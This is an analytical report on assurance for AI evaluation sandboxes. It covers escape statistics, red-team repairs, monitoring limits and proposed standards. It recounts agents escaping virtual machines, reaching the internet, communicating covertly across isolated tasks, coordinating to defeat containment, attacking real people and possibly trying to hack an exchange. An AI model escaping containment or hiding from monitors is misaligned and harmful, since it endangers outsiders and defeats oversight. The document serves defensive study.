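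Reading even 100 billion tokens would take one person about 5 million hours, so OpenAI must have relied on software to find the successful attacks. Software detects escapes more reliably than many other kinds of behaviour, because a program can check whether an agent reached a system it should not have been able to reach.

The agents succeeded in all three kinds of attack:

| Boundary | Finding | Reported repair |
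|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Some agents escaped hardened machines | Security patches for open-source software that isolates programs |
| Network | Some agents reached outside resources through internal services | Fixes to the flaws and settings that the exercise identified |
| Separation between tasks | Some agents communicated across isolated machines | New systems to detect hidden communication |

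The patches went to the Linux kernel, Moby (the project underlying Docker), and two tools for isolating programs, gVisor and Kata Containers. Other evaluators use the same software and can benefit from the patches once they install them. A public patch can also help attackers work out the flaw it fixes, which makes slow updates more dangerous.

Radar Digital reports that OpenAI has fixed the flaws it identified, but neither it nor Kitson says which repairs were in place by 1 October or how many findings fell into each category. Those counts would help outsiders only if they also knew how hard the agents had searched. Ten flaws found in the first hour would be alarming, but if the agents found ten over several weeks and none in the last few days, there might be few left for them to find.

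Two red teams that work separately can compare their findings to estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Suppose Team A finds 12 flaws and Team B finds 10, including 6 that Team A also found. Team B found half of Team A's flaws, so if it found half of all the flaws, the total is about 20. Together the teams have found 16, which leaves about 4. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The real number left is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. If both teams used the same model, their findings would overlap even more, which would make the estimate even lower.

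OpenAI says that its monitoring currently catches every attempt to bypass its security. Radar Digital says, more cautiously, that the tests found no simple route to the internet that monitoring would miss. The exercise tests the monitor fairly well because OpenAI ordered the attacks and knew which agents were attacking. It is less informative about agents that try to avoid attention, unless some of the attackers were told to do so.

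### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a tester runs 1,000 agents and none escapes. If each run has the same chance p of an escape and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)^1,000.

The chance of a clean result is 5% when the true escape rate, p, is about 0.3%. At higher rates the chance is smaller, so the tester can rule them out with 95% confidence, but cannot rule out 0.3% itself. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce about 300 escapes.

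For other sample sizes, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Escapes at that rate in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About 3 |

In Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs, about 1 in 23,500 was harmful. A reviewer picking runs at random would need to check about 70,000 (3 × 23,500) for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, but a single check of the network setting could have revealed the open connection.

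The average of 1 in 23,500 also obscures a large difference between environments. If, for example, 1% of the runs took place in environments with an open connection, all six harmful runs would fall among about 1,410 runs, a rate of 1 in 235. The rate of this kind of incident in the other 139,596 runs would be zero. Anthropic has not published the true share, which is needed to calculate how dangerous an open connection was.

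The average is also uncertain. If the six runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. But four of them used the same scenario, with the same clashing company name, so they were not independent. One more or one fewer scenario with such a fault could have changed the total considerably.

Testing environments is a better way to find misconfigurations than sampling runs. There are far fewer environments than runs, so testers can check every one. This removes the sampling problem, but the check itself can still miss an open path.

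Runs without an escape are better evidence about unknown flaws, but only if the agents were trying to escape. If agents try to escape in 1 of 500 ordinary runs, then 1,000 ordinary runs with no escapes show only that the sandbox withstood about two attempts. In 1,000 red-team runs, every agent tries to escape, so the same result is much stronger evidence that the sandbox works. Ordinary runs are still useful for estimating how often agents try to escape.

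The calculation also depends on the runs being independent, which OpenAI's July runs were not. METR found that the agents on the message board reached goals they could not have reached separately, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Tests of single agents cannot reveal an escape that requires this kind of cooperation. A red team should therefore include groups of agents that share services.

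Statisticians have a formula for how much shared conditions reduce the value of a sample:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number in each batch and ρ measures how strongly results within a batch are correlated. With a modest ρ of 0.1, 1,000 runs in ten batches of 100 provide only as much information as about 92 independent runs (1,000 / 10.9). As a rough guide, if no escapes are observed, the highest plausible escape rate is about 3%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 runs were independent.

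Finally, a test may record no escapes because nobody noticed one. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it when his article appeared. If the agent did try, the breach that OpenAI disclosed was not the only unauthorised activity that weekend, and a count based on OpenAI's own detections would have been too low.

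### Stronger models and weekly changes

Even a sound test result applies only to the model and system tested. On 8 May, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded by exploiting the same kind of flaw. The first agent's failure was therefore not proof that the service was safe.

Updated software can also fail to contain a model. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) reports that a model escaped from a virtual machine three times, twice after he had updated the software to stop it.

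A rough calculation shows how much less assurance a sandbox test gives against a stronger model. Suppose a red team spends 300 billion tokens attacking a repaired sandbox and finds no way out. By the same rule of three, this rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate above one escape per 100 billion tokens. If agents in a later evaluation spend 10 billion tokens trying to escape, the chance of an escape is at most about 10% (1 − e^−0.1). If a new model needs only a tenth as many tokens per escape, that limit rises to 63% (1 − e^−1).

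The calculation assumes that every token of effort has the same chance of success, which is unlikely, but it still suggests two rules for red-teaming. The red team should put in many times more effort than agents could put into escaping during the evaluation. The count of effort that has found no flaws should restart at zero whenever a stronger model is introduced or engineers repair a flaw the team found. OpenAI's exercise found flaws, so the tokens used before the repairs are not evidence that the repaired system is safe.

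Changes to the infrastructure can cause the same problem even when the model stays the same. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a week and each has a 0.5% chance of opening a path to the internet. The chance of at least one opening is about 10% a week, and the team should expect about five a year. If the team tests for these paths once a quarter, an opening will last an average of six and a half weeks before anyone finds it. If it tests before every run, no new run starts with a path that the test can detect.

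Testing the connection on every run will produce some false alarms. If the test wrongly reports an open path once in 1,000 runs, a programme as large as Anthropic's, with 141,006 runs, would have about 141 false alarms. Repeating the test automatically would clear many of them, and the remaining delays are minor compared with investigating an incident afterwards. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of model access to investigate OpenAI's July incident.

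Red-teaming is too expensive to repeat before every run, but part of it can be done continuously. In August, OpenAI said it was investing in automated tests in which its models keep attacking the boundaries of its research environment. Automated attacks can run on a copy of the current system and repeat whenever the configuration changes. Developers can then save larger exercises for a new model or a major redesign.

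Radar Digital reports that OpenAI has since made continuous security testing one of its criteria for authorising new training. For this to work, a failed test has to block the run automatically, and someone not responsible for the training schedule should decide on any exception.

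## Whether evaluation infrastructure needs its own assurance standards

OpenAI wrote its own criteria for authorising new training and decides whether it has met them. Most of the repairs made after the summer of 2026 share this weakness, because the organisation whose software failed is also the main source of evidence that the software now works. Assurance means documented evidence, which others can check, that a system does what its owner claims. A standard for evaluation infrastructure would specify what evidence an evaluator must produce, how often, and who checks it.

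Developers and governments have published several sets of practices since August 2026. These are voluntary or rest on private agreements, and most cover containment but not the accuracy of scores.

### Anthropic's rules for its partners

On 31 August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply in full when a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents. Customers who use models with the normal safeguards are exempt.

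| Area | What the partner has to do | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Use a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, keep the API keys outside it, and verify this before every evaluation | Who confirms that the partner did the check |
| Internet exceptions | Work out with Anthropic whether monitoring can reliably detect and halt runs that leave their scope | How reliable the monitoring has to be |
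| Sandbox testing | Have the model under test look for weaknesses and try to escape, under close supervision | How long it has to search |
| Solvability | Confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle | Whether the agent's actual prompt leads to the solution |
| Scope | State targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, as instructions and not as claims about the environment | What the agent should do when it is stuck |
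| Monitoring | Watch reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, alert a person to violations and end the exercise | How quickly the exercise has to end |

Each rule addresses a fault from that summer, and most are concrete enough to check, such as whether a partner tried the forbidden connections before the run. Anthropic also has a strong sanction, since it can withhold the model. But the published rules don't require an independent check on compliance or a report of it. Only the solvability rule protects the measurement as well as the public, and no rule covers graders, crashed runs or resource limits, so a partner could follow all the rules and still report a wrong score.

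The arrangement is also awkward because "every organisation" would include a government institute, so the company under assessment sets conditions for its assessor. The internet exception gives Anthropic a say in how realistic a test of its own model may be. Anthropic can reasonably reply that it is responsible for what its unreleased models do on other people's computers. Still, a partner such as Irregular works for several developers and could face different rules from each.

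Anthropic follows the practices internally too. It plans to refine them with its partners and extend them beyond evaluations, starting with companion rules for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5.

### Government guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November for any organisation that assesses the cyber capabilities of AI or tests it for use in cyber defence. The document focuses on tests in which an agent can execute code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which the testers have reduced the model's safeguards. The directorate advises organisations to start with threat modelling, which here means working out how an agent could misuse what it has access to, and warns them not to rely solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

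The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests. This makes sense because some of the summer's failures, such as UK AISI's open internet access, resulted from decisions rather than technical faults. The guidance is about containing agents, so it does not address the accuracy of their scores. It also does not cover production systems.

In the United States, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices from NIST, the federal standards institute; the NSA, the signals intelligence agency; and CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber security. The guidance refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, the government's current term. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), in the trade publication CyberScoop, calls *Key Practices* the most detailed federal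 guidance so far on securing sandboxes for model tests.

The ten practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, strict lists of permitted network destinations, and a monitored gateway for any traffic that must leave. They also advise operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to give outsiders a way to report incidents. Such a reporting channel would have helped Hugging Face when it could not tell whose agents had broken in.

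The definitions may prove more useful than the individual controls. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The policies can be implicit, and the agencies' example is exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error. So a developer could not easily exclude a case on the grounds that its prompt did not forbid the action or that an employee had left the network open. Actions caused by a malicious outsider's prompt injection do not count, since the agent was following someone's instructions.

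A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. A sandbox with an open connection that no agent misused would probably qualify. If evaluators counted these cases, they would learn how often their environments are open. Anthropic's public account of its 141,006 runs does not include that figure. A broken grader fits neither definition, even if it leads to a dangerous release decision.

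The closest US document to an assurance standard for evaluation scores is NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It covers choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation and reporting the results, so rules on grader errors and crashed runs would belong there. But the draft concerns automated benchmarks, while much of the risk lies in long agentic exercises where the score and the containment boundary depend on the same software.

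UK AISI hopes to work with industry to establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and is not seeking to mandate requirements. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) followed the Prime Minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for secure development. The institute thinks that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model.

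Standards could also come from international cooperation. In July, a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first best-practice guidance, according to UK AISI. Common guidance would help evaluators who now follow different rules set by each developer, but the network cannot enforce it.

### Whether audit and reporting laws reach the test lab

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both dates come from a voluntary accord signed in September.

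"Internal controls" could cover sandbox isolation, approval of internet access and the emergency stop, depending on how the standards are worded. How the standards treat contractors matters even more, because an audit that stopped at the developer's own network would have missed the open connection in Irregular's environments. Irregular, METR and the government institutes are not among the six companies, so the accord can apply to their infrastructure only through the developers.

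Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit is better suited to checking an organisation's procedures than the current state of its software. A team that makes 20 infrastructure changes a week will make about 1,040 between audits. The auditor can establish that the developer tests its network boundary before every run and can inspect the records, but the results of the auditor's own boundary test would soon be out of date.

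California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" but defines them narrowly. As passed, the law counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not have qualified as loss of control. Developers disclosed most of the summer's incidents voluntarily.

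In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi (2026) expects how California applies the law to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing the measurement problem. Its signatories commit to running model evaluations rigorously, with results that are internally valid and reproducible. A score that changes by several points with the memory limit arguably does not meet that standard. But the code does not list the checks a harness should pass, and it applies to the developers who sign it, not to every organisation that supplies their test software.

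Outside evaluators have also written a standard, AEF-1 (2025), which sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations, including sufficient technical access to the system under test. It helps evaluators refuse jobs they could not do properly, but it does much less to show developers or the public that an evaluator's own sandbox is secure.

### Laboratory accreditation

Other fields have long had to rely on equipment that might give wrong results. Testing laboratories, such as those that measure pollutants or the strength of steel, can seek accreditation under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. A national accreditation body sends assessors to the laboratory and accredits it only for specific kinds of test. The assessors check staff competence, impartiality, equipment and records, and whether the laboratory has validated its methods and estimated the uncertainty of its results.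 They return at least every two years.

Much of this would transfer well to AI evaluation. Validating a method resembles running a grader on cases with known answers. The standard also requires laboratories to validate the software that handles their data, and to authorise, document and validate changes before using them. The requirement on changes would have covered code changes that silently alter a score.

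A laboratory may treat commercial software in general use as sufficiently validated, within the range its makers designed it for. An evaluator might claim this exemption for Docker or a package service. Their makers did not design them to contain an AI agent that is trying to escape, so the exemption should not apply to containment.

Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency testing, in which several laboratories measure the same item and compare results. A common score for the comparison is

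E = (x − X) / √(U² + V²),

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and U and V are their uncertainties at roughly 95% confidence. An absolute value of E above 1 signals a problem.

Suppose that a model's true solve rate on a set of tasks is 50%, and that the organisers know this to within 1 point. A laboratory whose harness counts random crashes as failures gets 47%. With 500 runs, its uncertainty is about 4.5 points, so E = −3 / √(4.5² + 1²), or about −0.65, and the laboratory passes. With 2,000 runs, its uncertainty falls to about 2.2 points, E is about −1.2, and the laboratory fails. Proficiency testing can therefore detect a biased harness without anyone reading its code, if there are enough runs.

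Government institutes have already run tests together. Seah and colleagues described one such joint exercise with nine participants. UK AISI has built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. If the set of models were held fixed, a benchmark like it could serve as a common test of sandboxes.

Accreditation works less well where methods change quickly. A steel-testing laboratory may use one procedure for decades, while an evaluator often writes new tasks for each generation of models. Reference items are also a problem, because published tasks can end up in a model's training data.

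Accreditation mainly concerns whether a laboratory's results are valid. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens also needs biosafety rules, and an evaluator that handles dangerous AI agents would need equivalent safety rules.

### Tool qualification in aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators look at the tools that engineers use to write and check an aircraft's software. Under a guidance document called DO-330, a developer has to qualify a tool when relying on its output without checking it another way. The evidence required depends on what the tool could do wrong and how serious a failure of the aircraft's software would be. Level A software could contribute to a catastrophe, while level D software could have only minor effects. Tool qualification levels (TQLs) range from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least.

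| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers use the tool's result to justify dropping other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

AI developers could sort their own tools in much the same way. A grader that computes rewards during training belongs in the top row, because its errors become part of the model. Anthropic's accidental training on reasoning was an error of this kind. A grader in a safety evaluation can only fail to detect a problem, but it moves up a row if the developer uses its score to justify weaker safeguards or fewer tests.

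A monitor also needs stronger evidence that it works when it replaces human review than when it assists it, because no person then checks its output for mistakes. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test because people cannot read so much data.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, makes the value of a second check explicit. Engineers first ask whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the car or fail to detect one. If so, they ask how likely someone is to prevent or notice the fault. The answers give a tool confidence level (TCL), from TCL1, which requires no qualification, to TCL3, which requires the most. Applied to evaluation infrastructure, with harm to outsiders included, the results might look like this:

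| Part | Possible fault | Chance that someone notices | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score calculation, repeated by a second program | Wrong rule for crashed runs | High | TCL1 |
| Grader, with people reading a sample of transcripts | Accepts wrong answers | Medium | TCL2 |
| Network rules, with no connection test | Leaves the internet reachable | Low, because the run looks normal | TCL3 |

This approach encourages independent checks that take little effort. A team that tests the connection before every run is more likely to notice an open path, so it can justify less paperwork about the network rules. The approach also directs attention to the parts whose faults nobody would see, which caused most of the trouble in 2026.

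The analogy with tool qualification has limits. Qualification applies to a particular version of a tool in a particular setting, so frequent updates would create a lot of repeat work. ISO 26262 lets engineers count a tool's record of past use as evidence, but a sandbox's record with weaker models may be poor evidence that it will contain a stronger one. Unlike a compiler, an agent may also look for flaws in the process that checks it and hide what it does, while the usual estimates of whether someone would notice a fault assume that the fault is accidental. An aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before its aircraft can fly, but most frontier developers have no regulator who could reject their classification of their own tools.

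### Arguments for a dedicated standard

Some of the pressure for binding rules comes from the UK Parliament. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in AI regulation, including independent verification of safety claims, enforceable containment, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), Microsoft, which develops AI itself, also calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It wants governments to set safety and robustness standards and invest in secure infrastructure for the tests. Both documents cover frontier AI in general, and a standard for evaluation infrastructure would be one part of what they ask for.

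Their proposals make the accuracy of that infrastructure more important. Today a developer can look at a doubtful score, rerun the test and use its judgement. If the law made release depend on a government test, a developer whose release was delayed would challenge the test harness in court, and the government would need evidence that the harness worked.

Another reason is that evaluators deliberately remove protections in these tests that ordinary security work would keep. A general security audit may not check whether the task is solvable or whether the prompt describes the network correctly, yet both affected what agents did in the summer.

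Several organisations also had failures within a few months. Johnson writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the companies that reported such incidents, and that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. Their estimate is a guess, but it suggests that they have little confidence in the monitoring.

Irregular supplied environments to several of the companies, so the failures may be less independent than they look, and better contracts with that one supplier might have prevented a good share of them. But OpenAI's package service and UK AISI's open cyber ranges had nothing to do with Irregular. If one contractor's mistake can affect several competing developers, that is also a reason for common requirements on suppliers.

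### Arguments for using existing security standards

The US agencies instead built their ten practices on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its guide to incident response, with references to specific controls throughout. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants in May and lists updating the incident-response guide among the next steps. A practical advantage of building on these documents is that security teams already know them and auditors already know how to check compliance with them.

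Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI also ask why the companies rely on a small group of little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when established cyber security and incident-response firms exist. The established firms would probably be better at finding an open network path or a credential with too many permissions, but they have less experience of judging whether an agent understood that its target was real, or whether a grader measured the right skill. Accreditation would help because it would let a small organisation show competence in a specific kind of test without first becoming well known.

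The agencies' definitions also show the limits of the existing standards. They distinguish ordinary cyber security incidents, in which a system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. An agent can cause both at once, but it can also contact outsiders or make payments without authority, which a plan written for intruders might not cover.

The most common worry about any new standard is that technology will outpace it. The US agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details of their practices. A standard that named a particular container product would soon be obsolete, but one that required evaluators to try the forbidden connections before every run, grade known wrong answers and rehearse the emergency stop would still apply after the software changed. These requirements are easy to state, and evaluators would find it hard to satisfy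 them with a document alone.

Compliance costs would weigh most heavily on small evaluators. If compliance takes two full-time staff, that is a tenth of the workforce at a 20-person evaluator and a thousandth at a 2,000-person developer. The field could lose some of the small independent groups it most needs. Shared software can reduce the burden. UK AISI spent two years building its evaluation platform and has published much of it as an engineering playbook. Other organisations can adopt all five of the playbook's layers or only parts of them. Small teams that use it don't have to design a sandbox, but they still have to operate it properly.

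Requirements should also depend on how dangerous the test is, not on the size of the organization running it. A student who runs multiple-choice questions in an offline container needs very little oversight. Ten people running an unfiltered model with internet access can do as much harm as a large company.

The hardest objection to answer is that organisations may comply on paper while the real risk stays the same. On 7 July, UK AISI described using frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. Three weeks later, agents on its cyber range were attacking real people, although the network settings matched the approved plan. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories quickly locked down their environments, but their ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. A standard that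 only counted containment controls would encourage the same imbalance.

Requiring test results instead of documents would help. An evaluator could report how many planted errors its grader caught and how long its staff took to stop a run after an unannounced alert. The auditor would have to choose the errors and the time of the alert, or the evaluator would prepare for the test. Even then, someone has to question the plan itself, for example by asking why a cyber range needs the open internet. A suitable format is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, which UK AISI has been developing since 2024. In a safety case for an evaluation, the evaluator would have to justify allowing internet access, and a reviewer could reject the argument even if every setting matched the plan.

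On balance, the case for a new standard is stronger for scoring than for containment. Existing security standards cover most of what a closed sandbox needs, and a short supplement could add scope instructions, solvability checks and tests in which capable agents probe the sandbox boundary. No security standard covers graders or the treatment of crashed runs, and voluntary advice has not stopped widely used benchmarks from being released with serious faults. Laboratory accreditation is a good model for a scoring standard. As in tool qualification, the amount of scrutiny should be set by what depends on the result.

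### Outside evaluators' access to models

Stricter standards could also make it harder for outsiders to test models. Security worries were limiting access before the summer's incidents. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes developers' fears that an evaluator might leak trade secrets or details of a model's safeguards, carry knowledge from one company to its competitor, or, in an extreme case, use an unfiltered model for an attack. Setting up safeguards against these risks also takes up developers' staff time.

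Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model prompts and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. White-box access gives the evaluator the whole model, including the ability to train it further. They link these levels, together with increasing amounts of information about the model, to the EU code's three meanings of "appropriate" access: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes.

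They think developers can manage the risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. These methods could plausibly protect the developer's secrets from leaks. The summer's incidents raised a different problem, in which the evaluator's infrastructure lets the model reach other people, and a non-disclosure agreement does nothing to prevent that.

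This newer worry has already reduced evaluators' access. Anthropic briefly paused its external cyber evaluations because of a real fault, and resumed them under the new practices by the end of August.

The better-known case in September seems to have had another cause. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports that the White House asked both companies not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that the companies are American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The reported reason was therefore national priority, though a security motive cannot be ruled out because the institute had halted its own highest-risk tests at the time.

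Better assurance would not have solved that problem, because an institute with a perfect sandbox can still lack a model to test in it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. The Commons committee lists the lack of such a power among its ten gaps.

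The most direct conflict between security requirements and access is over the time available for evaluation. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic now asks evaluators to have the model attack the sandbox, which they can't do until they receive the model. If this check takes two days of a five-day access period, it uses 40% of the time before the first task begins. With 20 working days, the longest fixed period in Charnock and colleagues' comparison, it would use 10%. A developer that requires the check should therefore extend the access period to match, or the evaluation will be safer but find less.

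Charnock and colleagues expect emerging standards to reduce the hours that companies and evaluators spend negotiating terms. Under a shared standard, an evaluator could demonstrate once to an accreditation body that its sandbox, monitoring and stopping procedure work, then show the same evidence to every developer. Only the checks that need the new model would remain. But if developers wrote the standard by themselves, they could set requirements that a critical evaluator would struggle to meet, and evaluators would have an incentive to keep the requirements light. Accreditation bodies in other fields avoid both problems by being independent of the laboratories they accredit and of those laboratories' customers. AI developers and evaluators don't have such a body yet.
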